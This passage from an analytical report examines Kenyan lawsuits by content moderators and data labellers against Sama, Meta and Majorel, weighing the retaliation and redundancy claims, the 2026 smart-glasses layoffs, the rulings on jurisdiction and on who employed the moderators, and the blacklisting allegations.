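The moderators say they were made redundant in retaliation. In an account for the Data Workers' Inquiry (2024), former moderator Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan writes that Sama laid them off without warning. According to her summary of the lawsuit, Meta ended the contract because moderators had demanded better conditions and tried to form a union. Sama says it made the decision itself and followed Kenyan law.

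Some evidence supports Sama's version. Sama gave up text labelling as well as moderation, which it would not have needed to do to punish one group of moderators. It had also begun leaving such work in February 2022, when it ended its work for OpenAI, three months before Motaung sued.

But Sama raised the moderators' pay that March, which is strange if it was already planning to cut their jobs. The work also continued in Nairobi under Majorel, which was hiring while Sama was laying off moderators. This gives some support to the moderators' claim that the redundancy was a "sham", although a company that leaves a line of business does end its own jobs there, even if a competitor takes over the client.

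Sama may also have left because the lawsuit and the press coverage had made the contract not worth keeping. In that case, the moderators' complaints would have helped cause the job losses without either Sama or Meta intending to punish anyone. Proving retaliation would probably require private messages between the two companies about the decision.

The moderators could win their complaint about notice even if Sama had a genuine business reason. Section 40 of the Employment Act requires an employer to notify workers and a labour officer, choose fairly whom to dismiss, and pay severance. The employer must also give at least a month's notice or a month's wages instead. If the jobs lasted until the end of March, Sama's January notices gave people more than two months, which is long enough. The dispute would then be about whether Sama consulted anyone and whether the notices announced a proposal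 or a decision already made.

Sama's claim that it spent a year moving clients elsewhere weakens its case, because if it knew for a year that the work was ending, it had plenty of time to consult the moderators before January. The labour court suspended the redundancies that March while the case continued, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama has since said little about the dispute. It told the Guardian that the court had asked the parties not to discuss the case with the media, as quoted in News Sniffer's *I was a content moderator for Facebook*.

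### Smart glasses and the 2026 layoffs

Sama's staff also saw disturbing material in computer vision work. Sama's labellers reportedly reviewed images, video and transcripts from people's use of the AI assistant in Meta's smart glasses, which have a camera. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, reports emerged in February 2026 of workers seeing bank cards, nudity, sex and people using the bathroom. Some people in the footage did not know they were being recorded, and some faces remained visible despite filtering.

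Meta paused the work and then ended the contract. It said Sama did not meet its standards, according to AI Directory, a website that lists AI products. Alwala, speaking for Sama, said it is normal in the industry that "client programs evolve". Sama also said it had tried and failed to keep the work.

Meta's explanation would be more convincing if Meta named the standard that Sama had missed. Sama did not make the glasses or decide what their owners recorded. A laid-off worker called Grace told Tech Policy Press that Sama's staff did Meta's work in Meta's tools: "Everything was on their software, everything was on their apps." If her account is right, Meta had a large part in deciding what reached the labellers. Sama may still have broken Meta's rules in other ways, for example if its staff leaked confidential information.

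HapaKenya (2026) reports speculation that Meta was retreating from scrutiny. On 31 March Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed that it was investigating privacy violations involving the glasses, and Sama announced the layoffs just over two weeks later. The timing makes a link plausible, but Meta had paused the work before the regulator's announcement.

Sama issued a redundancy notice for 1,108 people on 16 April, citing section 40. Most of them worked on the cancelled programme, according to Capital FM. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Alwala promised counselling and help with the transition.

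The notice period is again in question. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026) reports that workers had six days' notice. One former employee says Sama dismissed him on 30 April, 14 days after the notice. Both periods are shorter than a month, so Sama would have had to pay wages in place of the missing notice.

### The smart-glasses case

That former employee, code-named MAE, is one of the people suing Meta and Sama. According to Muthoni, he says he had worked on Meta's content since 2017, the year Meta first hired Sama to label data. He says his first tasks contained only sexual material, which was not in his job description, and calls this forced labour. He also says he saw sexual and violent content involving children aged 13 to 18, and that when he objected, Sama gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign.

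MAE says he saw bombings, gunfights and strangling in real time on a later project called "live AI", which used the smart glasses. After details of the project leaked, Sama threatened staff over confidentiality and then declared their jobs redundant. He believes the dismissals were meant to keep the workers' grievances from being resolved.

The claimants have filed messages that support part of this account. On 5 March Anne Peace Ndwiga of Sama told staff not to comment to journalists about Sama or its clients, and to tell a manager if they were approached. An exit form also barred departing staff from discussing the company or their work for five years. These documents show that Sama tried to keep its staff quiet, but not that it dismissed 1,108 people to silence them. Losing the contract is a simpler explanation for cuts on that scale. The claimants could still get the non-disclosure agreement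 declared void without proving why they lost their jobs.

Another claimant, DHM, complains about longer hours. A document he filed lists a seven-hour schedule with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. From 14 January 2026 the schedule was eight hours and 26 minutes, with a 30-minute break. Muthoni also reports his claim that shifts increased from eight hours to nine in June 2026. June may be a mistake for January, since Sama had already announced the layoffs in April and January would fit the document better.

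The number of claimants is also uncertain. Muthoni reports that the 30 want Sh100 million each (about $770,000), or Sh3 billion altogether, but the reported total is Sh3.6 billion, which would be enough for 36 people. Either the number of people or one of the sums is wrong, unless the total includes something beyond the individual payments.

No defence to these claims has been reported. Muthoni's article ends with a denial by Meta, Sama and Majorel, who said that professionals looked after moderators' mental health. But Majorel is not a party to the smart-glasses case, so the denial almost certainly comes from the older case brought by about 185 moderators.

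TIME (2026) reported in November that Sama was liquidating. The lost Meta contract probably contributed, since it had supported a large part of the Nairobi operation. The liquidation could leave workers who win in court with little to collect from Sama. The Oversight Lab objected to this sort of problem, saying that outsourcing leaves workers "chasing a contractor", in Ngugi's words, while the client benefits from their work. For many workers, any compensation may now depend on whether a Kenyan court can make Meta pay.

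## Meta on who can be sued, and Majorel on blacklisting

Meta has made two arguments for removing it from the Kenyan lawsuits. It says Kenyan courts have no legal power to hear a case against it (no jurisdiction) because it is a foreign company, neither resident nor trading in Kenya. It also says it never employed the moderators. Either argument could be right without the other, since a foreign company can employ people in Nairobi, and a company with a Nairobi office can buy a contractor's services without employing the contractor's staff.

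The moderators want Meta and Sama to pay damages "jointly and severally", according to the April 2023 ruling on Kenya Law. That wording matters now that Sama is in liquidation, because the moderators could collect the whole sum from Meta alone if Meta stays in the case.

### Meta as a foreign company

Meta's best point was about procedure. Under Kenya's Civil Procedure Rules, anyone suing a foreign company needs the court's permission, called leave, to serve the papers abroad. Appeal judges had earlier held that a court gains jurisdiction over a foreign defendant only after that service. Motaung had not asked for leave. His lawyers had delivered the petition to a Nairobi law firm that said it acted for Meta, and a second firm then appeared for Meta and disputed the service.

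Meta also argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply outside the country. Both lawsuits are constitutional petitions, so a company that the constitution does not bind could not have violated anyone's rights under it. In court papers quoted in NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*, Meta's lawyers wrote that "Kenyan law cannot apply to" its American and Irish companies.

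The workers' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, answered in the Court of Appeal that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, that Meta earns revenue from them, and that it pays Kenya's digital service tax. She cited an Australian ruling that the American company Valve carried on business in Australia because it had many online customers there and earned significant revenue from them. Meta replied that a foreign company can trade in Kenya only after complying with the Companies Act.

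The two sides mean different things by "trading". Meta may well have no registered branch in Kenya, but a company that earns advertising revenue there is doing business in the ordinary sense. If Meta should have registered and did not, it breached the Companies Act, but that would not prove that it does no business in Kenya.

The constitutional argument is weaker, because the alleged mistreatment took place in Nairobi. Motaung did not have to prove that Meta traded in Kenya before serving it abroad, because the rules also allow service on a foreign company that is a "necessary or proper party" to a case against someone in Kenya, and Sama was in Kenya.

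### Who employed the moderators?

A lawyer for Meta told the court, "We have said from the beginning, we are not employers of the applicants," according to The Standard's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*. Meta relies on the written contracts. Motaung signed his with Sama, which accepts that it employed him. Joanne Redmond, a senior employment lawyer at Meta's Irish company, swore that Meta had no role in or influence over the redundancy and could not extend contracts it had not signed. Meta's lawyers added that the labour court can hear only disputes that arise from employment. On that view, the court would have no power over Meta even if Meta had an office in Nairobi.

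This is a serious argument, because companies routinely buy labour from contractors without becoming the employer. In a 2022 case about the logistics company Bolloré, the same labour court found that the outsourcing firm was the workers' only employer. But the judge in that case had the outsourcing agreement, whereas Meta had not produced its agreement with Sama's parent company when the court considered the moderators' case in June 2023.

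The workers say Meta controlled the job through its review software, SRT. According to their evidence in the June 2023 ruling published on Kenya Law, SRT timed even their bathroom breaks, and Sama's managers copied its performance figures onto payslips. Mutemi cited an earlier appeal decision, which held that a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot avoid liability when the worker is harmed.

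Sama's own evidence also weakens Redmond's account. Annpeace Alwala of Sama swore that the company had moved the moderators' last working day from 28 February to 31 March 2023 at Meta's request, to give the new contractor time to set up. If Alwala is right, Meta influenced the timing of the redundancy, though this does not show that Meta ordered it.

### The rulings from 2023 to 2024

| Date | Case | What the court did | What happened to the decision |
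|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Motaung case | Kept Meta in the case but required proper service abroad | The Court of Appeal upheld it |
| 20 April 2023 | Moderators' case | Rejected Meta's objection to jurisdiction | The Court of Appeal upheld it |
| 2 June 2023 | Moderators' case | Called Meta the principal employer and made interim orders | The Court of Appeal set it aside |
| 7 December 2023 | Moderators' case | Found that Meta was not in contempt | The moderators got 45 days to amend their contempt petition |
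| 23 January 2024 | Motaung case | Gave leave to serve Meta in the United States and Ireland | Meta had 21 days after service to respond |
| 20 September 2024 | Both | Dismissed Meta's jurisdiction appeals but set aside the June 2023 ruling | Both cases returned to the labour court |

In February 2023 Judge Jacob Gakeri of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court agreed with much of Meta's argument. In *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Ltd t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), he held that Motaung had needed the court's leave and had not proved that Meta carried on business in Kenya. He was "not satisfied" that the court had assumed jurisdiction. But he thought it premature to remove Meta from the case before its dealings with Sama had been examined, and he gave Motaung a chance to serve the papers properly.

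Nothias writes that Motaung's argument about Meta's extensive operations in Kenya helped convince the judge. But the passage he quotes is Gakeri's summary of Motaung's case, and Gakeri then found the point unproven.

The moderators' lawyers avoided this problem by getting leave on 20 March 2023, the day they filed. When Meta objected in their case too, Judge Mathews Nduma Nderi ruled in April that they had served Meta properly and that the alleged violations had happened in Kenya. He also held that a company with control over people can violate their rights even without a contract with them. He deferred the question of who employed the moderators to trial.

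In June, before a trial, Judge Byram Ongaya called the two Meta companies "the primary or principal employers" and Sama "merely the agent, foreman, manager or factor". Nothias and others call this the "true employer" finding. Ongaya reasoned that Meta owned the work, ran the digital workplace, set the standards and supplied the money for wages. He also held the missing outsourcing contract against Meta, because without it he could not tell which duties, if any, Sama had taken over.

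He then made broad interim orders, meant to last until the end of the case. He stopped the redundancies and extended the moderators' contracts. He ordered Meta and Sama to provide the medical and psychiatric care the moderators had asked for, and to put the foreign moderators' immigration papers in order. He also barred Meta from hiring moderators for the region through Majorel unless the existing ones kept their jobs.

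Ongaya reached these conclusions without any sworn evidence from Meta or Majorel. He struck out Redmond's affidavit, partly because it was dated 8 June although Meta had filed it on 9 May. He struck out Majorel's affidavits because the lawyer who witnessed them had no current practising certificate. These were the companies' own mistakes, but they left him to decide who the employer was on a one-sided record.

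### The failed mediation and the contempt ruling

Ongaya had encouraged the parties to settle, and in August 2023 Meta agreed to confidential mediation. Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya, was to lead it, and the parties had 21 days to settle. The talks collapsed in October. In Nothias's account, Mutemi, speaking for the workers' side, said the companies were "buying time", kept asking for extensions and then refused "to take accountability".

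That December, Sama said it was still "open and eager" to find a settlement with the moderators, according to TimesLIVE's *Kenyan judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). Meta declined to comment on that month's ruling and does not appear to have given a public account of the talks. The talks ran well past 21 days, which fits Mutemi's complaint about extensions. Because the mediation was confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether either side made a reasonable offer.

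The moderators also asked the court to punish Meta for failing to pay their wages as ordered. Nderi refused on 7 December, finding that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" breached the order (Malalo and Holland, 2023, *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*). "They did various things which they thought were lawful," he said. The finding was about Meta's intent, so Meta could still owe the moderators money.

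In January 2024, Gakeri gave Motaung permission to serve Meta abroad, 20 months after he filed his case. Gakeri said Motaung was seeking a chance to prove that Meta had played a significant part, even though his written contract was with Sama. Nation.Africa's *Meta loses bid to get out of rights violations case* reports that the judge also complained of a lack of good faith in settlement talks, but not whom he blamed.

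Nothias thinks one of Meta's main goals was to stall. Its objections did delay Motaung's case a lot, but his lawyers could have asked for leave at the start, as they did for the moderators ten months later. Gakeri had also agreed with Meta that they needed leave.

### The two appeal judgments of September 2024

On 20 September 2024 the same three appeal judges ruled against Meta in one judgment and for it in another. In the first, they dismissed both of its jurisdiction appeals. Meta had asked the labour court to remove it from the litigation without a trial, but its arguments depended on disputed facts, and it had filed no sworn evidence with its applications. According to the judgment on Kenya Law, a full hearing had to decide whether Meta did virtual business in Kenya, whether the violations happened there and whether it employed Motaung.

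The second is the Court of Appeal of Kenya's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). Sama, Meta and Majorel had all appealed against Ongaya's June 2023 ruling, and the judges set it aside "in its entirety". They said he had in effect written a final judgment before hearing the evidence, and that some of his orders were also final in effect. Extending the contracts could redefine the parties' rights while they still disputed who the employer was, and he had ordered medical care before any hearing on whether the moderators were ill and why.

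The companies said the moderators had produced only one medical report, which diagnosed insomnia. The psychiatric reports on more than 140 moderators reached the court less than three months after the appeal judgment, so a judge considering medical care now would have much more medical evidence.

In the other appeal, Meta argued that the earlier interim orders of March 2023 had run past the 14 days allowed by the labour court's rules. The appeal judges rejected that argument because courts have wider powers to protect constitutional rights. The lack of a time limit was also not the reason the June orders fell.

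### What remains of the "true employer" finding

The Court of Appeal set aside the "true employer" finding. Mutemi had argued that Meta could not appeal against it because it was only an observation, not one of Ongaya's orders. The judges accepted that it was not among the orders but said it could still prejudice the trial. The interim protection has also ended, because Nderi had extended the March orders only until a judge decided the moderators' application, and the Court of Appeal dismissed that application. Nothias's 2026 overview repeats the "true employer" finding without mentioning that the court set it aside.

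But the appeal judges did not rule out that Meta was the employer. The moderators can still use the evidence about SRT and Meta's standards at trial, and Alwala has admitted some of it. The outsourcing contract would be better evidence. If Meta again fails to produce it, a trial judge could hold that against the company, as Ongaya did.

The moderators may not need to prove employment for every claim. The appeal judges did not overturn Nderi's view that control can be enough, although they did not expressly endorse it. That view would help most with claims about health and working conditions. The redundancy claims depend more on who the employer was, because the duties in section 40 of the Employment Act fall on employers.

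### Why jurisdiction does not establish liability

A claim can still fail after a court accepts jurisdiction over it. When Meta asked to be removed from the cases, the judges only had to decide whether the claims were too hopeless to go to trial. To win damages, the moderators must prove that Meta employed them or controlled their work, that their treatment broke the law, and that it harmed them. Meta can contest all of this and keep arguing that it does no business in Kenya, a question the Court of Appeal left open. If the moderators win but Meta has no assets in Kenya, they may need help from an American or Irish court to collect the money.

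There are no reports that the labour court has issued the rulings it postponed in February 2026. Meta also lost the jurisdiction argument in a third case in April 2025, when the High Court refused to stop the lawsuit over hate speech in Ethiopia. That case was due back in court on 12 November 2026.

Kenya's politicians may yet help the companies. Gathimba argues that the government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has effectively taken Meta's side, and lawmakers have considered a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability.

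### Majorel's answer on blacklisting

The moderators claimed that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. As evidence, they told the court that some of them had applied to Majorel and learned that it had rejected them because they had worked at Sama. Messages giving that reason would be strong evidence that Majorel excluded Sama's staff, but weaker evidence that Meta told it to, because Majorel could have had its own reasons, such as not wanting to hire people who might sue its client.

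The June 2023 ruling describes only one application in any detail. Mahlet Yilma applied to Majorel, which did not hire her. Her exhibit was an email acknowledging her application, so it shows that she applied but not why Majorel turned her down.

Sven De Cauter, a director of Majorel Kenya, swore that the moderators' application rested on "rumours, unverifiable documents and insufficient evidence". He denied that Majorel had rejected Yilma in retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit, saying that Majorel was not a party to it and that Motaung was "a stranger" to the company. This does not answer the main allegation, because Majorel would not have needed a grudge against Motaung if its client had told it whom to avoid.

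The court rulings record no specific denial by Majorel that Meta gave it such an instruction. De Cauter came closest, saying that Majorel set its own recruitment criteria and had sole discretion over whom to hire. Redmond swore that Meta had no involvement in its contractors' recruitment, which would rule out an instruction if true. Outside court, Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had given the instruction, and Majorel said it did not comment on litigation. Companies facing a lawsuit often decline to comment, so these responses are not much evidence either way.

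No court has found that the blacklisting happened. Ongaya prohibited Meta and Majorel from rejecting qualified moderators because they had worked for Sama, but he thought the companies had not really contested that order, and he called its terms "a declaration of the law". The order ended with his other orders in September 2024.

Majorel had a better case against the order that stopped Meta from using it to replace the moderators. De Cauter said the company had spent about Sh200 million (roughly $1.5 million) on recruitment, staff and premises by March 2023, although Ongaya noted that he produced no documents to support the figure. Majorel's lawyer later told the Court of Appeal that the orders, which were meant to protect the moderators, had kept Majorel from doing the work and forced it to lay off more than 200 of its own staff. Majorel announced those layoffs in October 2023, and the jobs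 ended that December.

The same lawyer made a weaker argument when he said that the moderators had sought nothing from Majorel for discrimination. The April 2023 ruling lists a demand that Meta and Majorel pay Sh1 million to each moderator the companies refused to hire for having worked for Sama.

Majorel's recruitment records would be a much better test of the allegation than anything in the rulings so far. They should show how many of Sama's moderators applied, how many Majorel hired, and the reasons its recruiters gave for rejecting the others. Majorel needed people to do the same job in many of the same languages. If it turned down every experienced applicant from Sama, it would be hard to believe this was a coincidence.
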